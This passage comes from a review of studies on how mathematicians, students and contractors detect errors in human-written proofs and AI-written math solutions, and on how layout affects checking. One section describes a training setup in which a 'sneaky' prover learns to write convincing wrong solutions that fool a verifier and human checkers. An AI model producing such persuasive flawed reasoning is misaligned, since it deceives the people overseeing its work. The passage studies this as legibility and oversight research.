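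Still, the findings matter for how to ask readers to judge a proof step by step. The theorem guarantees that the line n = 3m in argument (d) is true, so a reader asked whether that line is true should say yes. But a reader asked whether it follows from the previous line, without using the theorem, might notice that the argument assumes its conclusion. Proving the converse shows up here as an error between two neighboring lines, though it seems like a flaw in the argument as a whole.

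Whether such a question would help weaker readers depends on why they don't already check the links, for which Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations. Students may not recognize when a line needs a warrant, or they may recognize it but put too little effort into finding one. Both students and mathematicians looked back more on the links that needed warrants, which partly supports the second explanation. Asking about every link could help students who put in too little effort, but not those who lack the necessary knowledge.

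### Whether mathematicians skim first

Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first read through a proof for its overall structure and then go back over the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and likewise distinguished "zooming in" on individual lines from "zooming out" to see how large parts of the argument fit together. If experts need an overview before they can judge the details, a procedure that reveals a proof one step at a time would deprive them of that overview.

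The eye movements in Inglis and Alcock's study did not show readers skimming a proof before reading it closely. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their reading time, and the students after 66%. The figures were almost the same for argument (b), even though its two cases and contradiction give a skimming reader some structure to look for. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so in the study.

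Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that the original study's analysis was flawed and that a finer one gave evidence of skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, answered that the finer analysis rested on an invalid assumption. The original study's proofs might also have been too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded mathematicians reading whole research papers and individual proofs within them. They again found no evidence of skimming.

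The recordings are better evidence than the interviews of how readers' eyes move, since people often describe their own expertise inaccurately. But the mathematicians may have been describing a real practice other than skimming. In Weber's sessions, seven of the eight identified the method of proof before checking individual lines, mainly by looking at what the argument assumed, which takes only a line or two. One of them rejected (d) as soon as he saw that it assumed the conclusion. A stepwise procedure that keeps the theorem in view would still allow this kind of check.

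### When mathematicians disagree

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians show remarkably uniform agreement about whether an argument is a proof, though they had not tested any mathematicians. But in the table above, five of the 12 mathematicians who read alone rejected (b), the only one of the four arguments that Selden and Selden regard as a proof. One of the five thought it had most of the right ingredients, but in the wrong order and without enough explanation.

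The disagreement over (c) had more to do with what the student was allowed to assume. Everyone in Weber's study saw that a standard theorem about primes would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the student could use it. Some reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class had already proved that theorem, so the student had to justify the step. One mathematician would not give a verdict without knowing what the class had covered.

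Inglis and Alcock's participants split six to six in their verdicts on a calculus argument. The argument uses the rule for integrating powers of x, and lets the power approach −1, to derive that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm. One mathematician objected that it used a limit involving the exponential function without defining that function or the logarithm. Usually, the logarithm is defined first and the limit is proved later. She expected the argument to work but couldn't tell what assumptions it relied on.

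A larger survey also found substantial disagreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Respondents who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because one gap is enough to reject an argument, while accepting it requires being sure there are none.

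Mathematicians can agree closely on whether an argument is a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), who report the figures, more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook-style proofs and rejecting an argument from empirical evidence. They were divided on the other two, with 62% accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepting a purely visual one. The participants knew that these two were unusual and that colleagues might disagree about them.

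These studies support treating expert verdicts as correct when an argument contains a definite mistake or follows a standard pattern with its reasons filled in, but not when the question is how much an author may leave out. A student who rejects argument (b) raises a false alarm by Selden and Selden's standard, but agrees with five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians. For this reason, Inglis and Alcock did not score anyone's answers for correctness. Graders of model-written proofs face the same problem, and experimenters can reduce it by telling readers which theorems a solution may use without proof.

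### Training readers and rewriting proofs

If experts search for warrants and beginners don't, it seems natural to teach beginners to search. Self-explanation training, which comes from research on science texts, teaches readers to stop at each line and explain to themselves how it connects with earlier lines and with what they already know. Inglis and Alcock cite an experiment in which school students who explained a biology text to themselves learned more than students who read it twice, and another in which a short training package raised comprehension test scores by 30%. They suggest adapting the method to proofs by having readers decide whether a line needs a warrant, work out what the warrant is, and then judge it.

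Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested self-explanation training with mathematical proofs in 2014, but they measured comprehension, not error detection. Readers taking a comprehension test can normally assume that the proof is correct, so they do well by supplying whatever reason a line seems to need. Someone looking for errors has to consider that no such reason exists. JB accepted argument (a), which was flawed, because he generously repaired it, and the same kind of effort would have helped with a correct proof. Training might still improve detection, since a reader who tries and fails to explain a line has reason to suspect an error there. Comprehension scores can't show which effect is larger.

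Proof writers can also make the reader's job easier by stating more of the warrants, so that the reader only has to judge each reason instead of noticing that one is missing and guessing what it was. Inglis and Alcock proposed this, along with replacing some symbols with words, but tested neither change. They warned that too much detail could make readers less engaged and distract stronger students. Lamport's and Leron's structured formats go further in the same direction. Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested structured proofs, but their study, like the trial of self-explanation training, measured comprehension rather than error detection.

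Weber summarizes a 1989 study in which Martin and Harel found that prospective elementary school teachers often judged an argument by its form. They would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format, which sets each statement beside its reason, and reject valid proofs written in ordinary paragraphs. A layout meant to make each step easier to check can therefore also make a flawed argument look more like a proof.

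### From student proofs to model-written ones

The four arguments that the three experiments share are clumsily written. In argument (a), for example, even a weak reader could object to the confused notation. In a model's solution, the mistake is more likely to be in a clear, confident sentence. Some students in Selden and Selden's study took ease of understanding as a sign of correctness, so fluent prose could plausibly make them miss more errors. It might also lead them to raise fewer false alarms, because some objections to sound student work are about its style.

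Mathematicians' reading habits may also lead them to miss errors in model-written proofs. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they tend to assume a strange assertion is wrong if a student wrote it, but would work hard to make sense of the same assertion from a mathematician. A model may write like a mathematician but make errors as basic as a student's, and a reader who gives it the benefit of the doubt could then invent a justification for a step that has none. Mathematicians in these experiments caught every clear mistake, but they believed students had written almost all of the arguments containing them. The one exception was an argument about primes, which the experimenters presented as a submission to a mathematics journal.

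The arguments were also very short, and the longest flawed one had nine lines. Four of the arguments were for the same elementary theorem, which Selden and Selden's students had already tried to prove. Few readers of a model's solution have tried the problem first, and a long solution has many more steps to check. But all of these arguments were for true statements, so readers couldn't reject one by finding that its conclusion was false, as they could with the cosine solution.

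## Experiments on students and other non-specialists checking model solutions

Someone who sees only a model's final answer has to solve the problem, or at least estimate the answer, to judge whether the model is right. Someone who also sees the model's reasoning can check that instead, which should be less work, but fluent reasoning may also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues compared the two situations directly and found no benefit from seeing the reasoning.

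### Judging with and without the reasoning

The experiment used 40 problems from MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. The 40 problems were about as hard as those on the AMC 10 and 12, contests for American high-school students. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each of the 19 undergraduates judged eight answers shown alone and eight shown with the model's full solution, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. They had at most four minutes per problem, with no scratch paper, calculator or web search, and the more accurate students earned more.

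The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly (127 of 152) when they saw only the answer and 80.9% (123 of 152) when they also saw the solution. Treating the judgments as independent, which is only roughly true, the 95% interval for the effect of showing the solution runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for these students, but the experiment can't distinguish a small benefit from a small harm.

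These students were also good at the task before they started. Zhu and colleagues tested applicants on six model solutions, asking them to judge each one and name the faulty step in any that were wrong. They admitted only people who got the one grade-school problem and at least four of the five competition problems right. Anyone who could solve most of the problems mentally had little to gain from a written solution. The students finished the whole session in 27 minutes on average, or about a minute and a half per problem including some ratings, so most of them probably weren't short of time.

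Weaker readers might benefit more from seeing the solution. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 40 items to three small AI models and made them answer without working anything out first. The models were right 55% of the time when given only the answer and 85% of the time when given the solution. Students who can't solve the problem may be in a similar position, but the screening test excluded them.

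The students' task was also to judge the final answer, so they could ignore the model's reasoning if they had their own. Their accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether they found the faulty step.

### Detection and false alarms in physics

Zhu and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each condition, which doesn't show whether students tended to accept too many solutions or reject too many. Deutsch and Oca (2026) do show this in a physics survey, *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They gave 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a brief explanation by GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong.

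The students rejected the wrong answers 70 times out of 76, a detection rate of 92%. They also rejected the right answers 16 times out of 76, a false-alarm rate of 21%. Balanced accuracy was about 86%. The students rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, but 12 of the 16 false alarms were on one question about electricity and magnetism.

The questions came from two well-known tests of basic physics concepts, and everyone in the survey had taken or was taking a relevant course. Many students could therefore probably answer them without the model's help. Students who used AI tools more often tended to do worse (a rank correlation of −0.36). But each student judged only four answers, so changing one or two verdicts could move a student far up or down the ranking. The correlation also can't show whether using AI makes people less careful or whether weaker students use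 it more.

### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to spot?

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but readers may find the remaining ones harder to catch. To investigate this, Zhu and colleagues used the measure described earlier, which they call balanced verifiability. It averages a reader's accuracy over four groups of answers.

The following figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on grade-school word problems:

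| Model's answer | Baseline verdict, without the reasoning | Accuracy with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 56% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 78% |
| Right | Rejected | 81% |
| Right | Accepted | 94% |

The average is 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The first row shows the most worrying case, a wrong answer that looks right. The reasoning exposed the mistake there only slightly more than half the time.

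Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, and most of the difference came from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model through its training. On grade-school problems, accuracy on the wrong answers that the baseline reader had accepted fell from 72% to 60% after a stage that trained the model on preferences between responses. They suggest that this training makes all of a model's explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones.

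All of these scores came from AI raters, however. The 19 students judged only the 40 items described above, and nobody tested whether people find stronger models' mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues justify using AI raters by their agreement with the students, which reached a kappa of about 0.5. But two readers who are usually right will often agree, even if they make completely different mistakes. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and two readers have accuracies a and b on both right and wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

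kappa = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

| What the AI raters saw and did | Kappa with students | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, after reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Full solution, immediate verdict | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Full solution, after reasoning | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The third row, the setting Zhu and colleagues chose for judging solutions, gives a little evidence that the same items fooled students and AI raters. The other rows give almost none. The AI raters are about as accurate as the students, but that doesn't show that the same solutions mislead both.

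Scores may also be lower because strong models mostly fail on hard problems, where any mistake is harder to find. Sorting answers by the baseline verdict partly controls for difficulty, but two problems whose answers the baseline reader misjudges can still differ greatly in difficulty.

The AI raters also responded differently to changes in style and changes in content. Rewriting solutions to grade-school problems in a more professional, more structured or simpler style lowered the scores of all three small models. Their scores rose when the rewriting method compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and let disagreements show in the text. For one of the models, accuracy on wrong answers that the baseline reader had accepted rose from 42% to 61%. Whether students would benefit in the same way is untested.

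### Training a model to be right or to be easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment with people, which varied the model's training but not the kind of problem. The researchers trained models of the GPT-4 family, much weaker than today's, on grade-school word problems. They had 75 paid contractors judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no paper or calculator. About half the solutions each contractor saw were wrong. The researchers removed four contractors who did no better than chance and analyzed the remaining 15,983 judgments.

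OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors who checked the solutions could reliably tell whether the starting model's were correct. As training went on, they became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the most heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

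Some of this effect is likely due to length. A contractor with 45 seconds can read all of a short solution but perhaps only half of a long one, and contractors were told to guess if they ran out of time. With unlimited time, the gap might have been much smaller for long but readable solutions, though it would presumably have remained for unintelligible ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model whose solutions were easy to check. They alternated between two stages:

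1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model, the prover, learns to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are right, and in its "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.

The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so tricks that once fooled it stop working. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did as well on these as on the starting model's solutions, even though the trained model solved considerably more problems. But this model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for right answers.

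The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. In a later example, two flatmates equally split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The model divided 1,150 by 400, wrote 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and charged each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The error is in a single step, and any adult could find it with a calculator, but the contractors had to catch it in their heads while reading under time pressure.

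The human evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker than the rest. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors worked under a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results, and warn that the pilot may be flawed.

The main experiment is strong evidence that the way a model writes affects how well people can check its solutions, because the same pool of readers judged every version. It is less informative about skill, because Kirchner and colleagues don't divide the contractors by mathematical background, and removing the four weakest readers took out some of the people who might have struggled most. Contractors were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but an automatic check of the final answer decided which solutions counted as correct. A contractor who rejected a solution because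 of a bad step would therefore have been marked wrong if its final answer was right.

### Undergraduates and professors in the same study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics used a chat tool called CheckMate to get help with undergraduate-level proofs. They talked to three OpenAI models of the time, all much weaker than today's, without knowing which was which. Participants first said how confident they were of solving the problem on their own, then rated each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The study collected 25 entries and 261 exchanges.

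Some participants with low confidence rated wrong responses as completely correct. In one case, the model said a polynomial had degree n when its degree was n + 1, and built the rest of its argument on that. In another, it treated a matrix as symmetric, though it need not be. A mathematician on the research team identified these mistakes afterwards. One would expect readers without the relevant background to miss such errors. Some participants also admitted to checking lazily.

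But the study can't show how often this happened at each level of skill. Participants chose their own topic and wrote their own questions, so no two groups read the same responses. Collins and colleagues did not have an independent verdict on every response, so a high rating might reflect a correct proof or a missed error. They recorded participants' level of mathematical education and experience with AI, but for privacy did not track individuals, so they couldn't tell whether two entries came from the same person. They recommend having outside experts check the conversations. The ratings would then give a detection rate, although professors and undergraduates would still have judged different material.

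The two ratings were also strongly correlated (0.83), although there were exceptions. One participant found several critical errors in a response but still rated it somewhat helpful because it had the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem. People using a model as an assistant may therefore knowingly keep a flawed solution.

### Mistakes by a chatbot tutor

Students who use a chatbot to learn a subject are seldom asked to judge each answer, so they have to suspect errors on their own, often in material they don't yet understand. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook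 and search engines. They could report any chatbot response with a button beneath it, and they earned a small bonus for valid reports.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Li works. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Some learners presumably noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% may understate how many became suspicious. But the low scores suggest that the errors misled many learners.

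A plausible reason, based on interviews, is that some learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

Non-native speakers of English and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Learners with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in their practice problem scores when the chatbot made errors, but this doesn't by itself show that they noticed fewer of them.

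*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on prior knowledge. The experiment randomly assigned 252 learners to versions of a tutoring system whose model-written feedback on twelve math problems was always right, wrong half the time, always wrong, or absent. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who had scored higher on a pre-test were better at recognizing the wrong feedback as inaccurate. These ratings can't be converted into a share of errors caught, so the experiment supports the idea that knowledge helps but doesn't show how much.

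In Steinbach and colleagues' study, learners who received only wrong feedback improved more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused, and the researchers suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues) also found that learners gained more from wrong explanations than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. Similarly, in older research cited by Nagashima (2026), students who corrected flawed worked examples understood the material better than those who studied only correct ones. Test scores are a poor substitute for a detection rate, because Li and colleagues' learners did much worse after encountering errors, while Steinbach and colleagues' learners did better than those who received no feedback.

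*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with a similar chatbot, found that shorter responses helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A constant warning doesn't show which responses are wrong, so learners may have relied on all of them less.

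### Comparing the rates

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect a detection rate:

| Study | Problems | Share flawed | Time and aids | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | High-school competition | Half | Four minutes, no paper | Undergraduates who passed a checking test | 81% accuracy with the reasoning, 84% without |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Grade-school word problems | Half | 45 seconds, no paper | Contractors, minus four at chance level | Errors nearly doubled after training for right answers alone |
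| Deutsch and Oca | Introductory physics, multiple choice | Two of four | Online survey, no AI tools | Engineering students with relevant courses | 92% detection, 21% false alarms |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Introductory statistics | Planted errors on particular topics | Textbook and web search | College students and adults learning the topic | About 15% of errors reported |

The gap between 92% and 15% is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to skill alone because the studies also differed in other ways. Deutsch and Oca's students knew the subject, were told to judge each answer, and saw as many wrong answers as right ones. Li and colleagues' learners were new to the subject, were busy with something else, and had to decide for themselves that a response needed checking. An experiment could separate these influences by asking beginners to judge every response, or by having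 people who know statistics use the faulty tutor.

For readers who know the material and are looking for mistakes, accuracy of 80–90% seems realistic on short problems with a definite answer. Proofs may well be harder, since Inglis and Alcock's undergraduates, who had no final answer to check, could barely tell sound arguments from flawed ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, students could often solve the problem themselves instead of following the reasoning, and they did slightly better without the reasoning. Readers can't do this when a problem is too hard for them to solve, which is when people most want a model's help.

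## Experiments comparing ways of laying out the steps

Readers who can't solve a problem themselves depend on the model's written reasoning, so its layout could matter a good deal to them. Several research groups have varied the layout while keeping the reasoning roughly the same.

One of their problems concerns a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and asks for its area in square feet. Suppose a model answers: "The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet. The area is 5 + 10 = 15 square feet." The last calculation should be a multiplication, which gives 50. A designer could present this solution in several ways:

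- as a paragraph of plain text
- as separate steps, which the reader reveals one at a time with a button
- as a short program, with lines such as "area = width + length"
- as a graph, with arrows running from boxes for the width and length to a box for the area
- as a plan ("convert both sides to feet, then find the area") followed by the calculations
- as a series of smaller questions ("How wide is the floor in feet?"), each with its answer

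The first four layouts contain the same reasoning. The plan and the smaller questions add new text, which matters when comparing the experiments.

In the two main experiments, readers decided whether a solution contained an error and, if so, named the faulty step. None of the layouts required stepwise judgment, in which readers give a verdict on each step before going on. The experiments therefore test whether displaying steps separately helps, and readers can still skim steps displayed that way.

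### Four displays of the same solutions

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four displays and analyzed results from 125 of them. Each student judged ten four-to-seven-step solutions to grade-school word problems, with no time limit. An AI model labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and the researchers generated all four displays from those labels, so the underlying reasoning stayed the same.

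| Display | Correct verdicts | Correct step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly better at both judging correctness and naming the faulty step with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. The evidence is strongest for the graph. The improvement with the step-by-step text display was barely significant (p = 0.047 for judging correctness and 0.045 for naming the step). The three interactive displays did not differ significantly in how accurately students judged correctness.

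Step-by-step text improved localization by 13 percentage points and verdicts by 7, contrary to the earlier prediction that localization would improve less than detection. Some of the localization gain may reflect easier reporting, because students typed the error's location into a text box, and a location is easier to describe when the display separates the steps. A student reading a paragraph could notice the mistake and still describe its position badly.

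It's also unclear which feature helped. Besides showing steps separately, all three interactive displays put the problem and a short summary in a second panel and gave each variable its own color. All but the program-like display revealed one step at a time, yet its readers did about as well as those who had step-by-step text. Revealing steps one at a time is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

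The students had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems were meant for grades 3 to 8. The students presumably knew enough to check every step, so the better displays must have helped them pay attention or keep track of the numbers. That fits the prediction that separate steps help readers who know enough but lose their place. The experiment doesn't show whether the displays would help readers who lack the knowledge.

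### Nine flawed solutions out of ten

Each student saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90% on verdicts, higher than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues wanted each student to see all nine types of injected error, and thought a balanced set of 18 solutions would be too tiring. They could instead have shown each student five flawed and five correct solutions, and rotated the error types among students.

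With only one sound solution per student, each display's false-alarm rate rests on about 31 judgments. If the measured rate were 20%, the true rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower. The verdict percentages alone leave room for very different conclusions:

| Display | Supposed false-alarm rate | Detection rate this implies | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10% | 72% | 81% |
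| Graph | 50% | 90% | 70% |

In this hypothetical case, the graph makes readers more suspicious and worse at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, yet 85.6% of their verdicts are still correct. Whatever the actual false-alarm rates were, graph readers caught at least 84% of the flawed solutions, while plain-text readers caught at most 82%. Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the localization results, since students had to name the faulty step.

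Layout can change how willing people are to accept a solution. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave 63 university students model answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw colored highlights linking phrases in the answer to facts in the question, while others saw the same text without color. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47 and the false-alarm rate from 21% to 16%, but the detection rate fell from 72% to 55%. Balanced accuracy fell from about 76% to 70%. Judging by the spread among students, the drop in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in false alarms could be.

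Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy on real collections of problems. By their figures, this holds only when more than about three-quarters of the answers are right. But a reader who accepted every answer would also score well on such a collection, and a reader checking for mistakes would probably not want to miss 17 more of every 100 wrong answers to work faster.

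Zhou and colleagues took the idea of color-coding partly from this work. Since their readers caught more errors, either the other features outweighed any harm from the colors, or coloring variables has a different effect from highlighting facts. An experiment that added one feature at a time could show which explanation is right.

The statistics in Zhou and colleagues' paper also contain mistakes. It gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdict accuracy, localization and response time. Three different outcomes would almost never agree to two decimal places, and the value is implausible for response time, where the averages differ by at most 7 seconds and individual times vary by about 40 seconds. The paper also gives a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8 for one pairwise test, but U can only be a whole or half number. The percentages may well be right, but the significance levels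 need recalculating from the original data.

### Six versions of one problem

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used a more balanced mix of sound and flawed solutions and reached a less favorable view of added structure. They recruited 50 people through university classes and compared six formats for solutions written by GPT-5. The formats were an answer with no request for reasoning, step-by-step reasoning, several independent attempts at the same problem, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a stored solution template adapted to the problem.

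The researchers kept only the problems that the model answered correctly in every format, which left 27 of 140. They planted errors in some of the solutions. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem with solutions in all six formats. For each solution, they picked the step they thought was wrong or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct step, among readers who named one |
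|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without requested reasoning | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
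| Template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Lim and colleagues emphasize that readers raised false alarms 2.7 times as often with subproblems as with plain steps. The counts were five false alarms and two. If the judgments were independent and the formats equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the solution was correct, so some of these readers may not have believed they had found an error.

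The gap in finding the faulty step between readers of plain steps (21 of 22) and plan-then-solve (12 of 21) is much less likely to be chance, at about 1 in 250 by the same sort of calculation. Six formats make 15 possible pairs, so one large difference is less surprising than it would be with only two formats. But readers of the template format were also poor at finding the faulty step. Subproblems and plain steps differed by only one missed location.

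However, the errors may not have been equally clear in each format. Of the 21 readers who found the faulty step in a plain solution, 10 also classified the error as the researchers had, for example as a wrong calculation. None of the 12 who found it in a plan-then-solve solution did. The errors planted in plan-then-solve solutions seem to have been harder to describe, which may have made them harder to locate too.

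Detection was above 90% in every format, even the one written without a request for reasoning. Participants could compare the six versions, and if two gave different answers, at least one had to be wrong. Of the 153 readers who named a step in a flawed solution, 148 said the error affected the final answer. The high detection rates may therefore reflect the chance to compare versions more than the quality of any format. Comparing versions could also help readers locate an error, since a sound version shows where a flawed one goes wrong, but someone using a chatbot normally has only one solution.

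Only some of the tasks were mathematical. A third were grade-school word problems, a third were factual questions that required combining several documents, and the rest came from a set of reasoning tasks that includes arithmetic, dates and ambiguous pronouns. Each participant worked on only one of these three kinds. On the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only the subproblem and template formats. The plain format's sound solutions therefore include all of its factual answers, while some of the corresponding subproblem answers were flawed. A format may look better in the table partly because its questions were easier.

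### Separate steps and extra structure

The two studies changed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether structure helps. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary paragraphs with displays that separated the steps and added interactive controls, colors and summaries. Lim and colleagues divided every format into steps, including the plain one, and offered no comparable set of interactive aids. Their experiment mostly tests the effect of adding a plan, a template or a list of subproblems to a solution already divided into steps. Separating the steps could help readers even if these additions do not.

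The bathroom problem shows why a plan might be unhelpful. The plan "Convert both sides to feet, then find the area" is correct, so reading it doesn't help the reader find the faulty addition. It also adds a statement the reader could wrongly object to, just as each extra step in the earlier calculation added another chance of a false alarm. A reader might blame the plan for not explaining how to find the area, and so name the wrong step.

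Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions could differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure. Zhou and colleagues controlled the content more carefully, so their results are better evidence about layout, even though their set of solutions was unbalanced. Neither study isolates the effect of breaking a paragraph into numbered steps without changing anything else.

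Research on human-written proofs also suggests that giving readers an overview of a proof is different from helping them check it carefully. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014), students who read structured proofs were better at identifying a good summary than those who read ordinary ones. But they did somewhat worse on questions about the justifications within the proof, which someone looking for errors needs to understand, though the difference was usually not statistically significant. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* cites other work in which new ways of presenting proofs were no better than the standard one, or even worse.

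Neither changes of style nor wording that expressed a suitable degree of confidence helped the AI raters in Zhu and colleagues' study. This doesn't contradict the benefit that Zhou and colleagues' students got from better displays, because AI models may not lose their place in a long paragraph as people do.

### Preference and performance

Graphs may suit only some kinds of reasoning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, showed 204 people the same arguments as text or as a graph. Participants answered a question alone, read a model's argument without being told the model's answer outright, and then gave a final answer. On verbal logic puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a park, people who saw graphs followed wrong arguments 14 percentage points less often than people who read text. The benefit appeared on hard puzzles (20 points) but not on easy ones.

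On visual puzzles, where participants had to complete a pattern of shapes, graphs made people 19 points more likely to reject a correct answer and 23 points less likely to replace a wrong one with the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that arrows can represent the links in a verbal deduction, but that readers of a visual argument have to keep going back to the picture. Word problems are probably more like the verbal puzzles, though a geometry proof that relies on a diagram might be closer to the visual ones.

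People were less satisfied with graphs on the verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. A designer who asks users which display they like could therefore choose the worse one.

Lim and colleagues report a similar mismatch, but the preferences in their study were close. Plan-then-solve was the most popular format, with 13 of 50 participants choosing it as the most helpful overall. Plain steps and subproblems each got 11 votes. Participants most often picked subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and they did locate errors well in that format.

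In Zhou and colleagues' study, students who used the graph performed best and were the most satisfied. But students gave step-by-step text low ratings for helping them identify errors, even though those who used it outperformed those who used plain text. Each student used only one display, so the ratings don't show which one students would choose after trying all four.

Some evaluations rely almost entirely on users' opinions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that draws a model's reasoning as a network of steps and marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen people tried it and rated its help in locating errors 6.25 out of 7 on average, but the researchers gave them no other display to compare it with. In a separate test, the automatic checker behind the red marks found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty, so a reader who trusted the marks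 would object to many sound steps.

That tool also displayed much longer reasoning than Zhou and colleagues' graph. One of its mathematical examples had 97 steps, and some users complained that the many crossing links were impossible to follow. Good results with four to seven steps may not hold for solutions that long.

### Skill and stepwise judgment together

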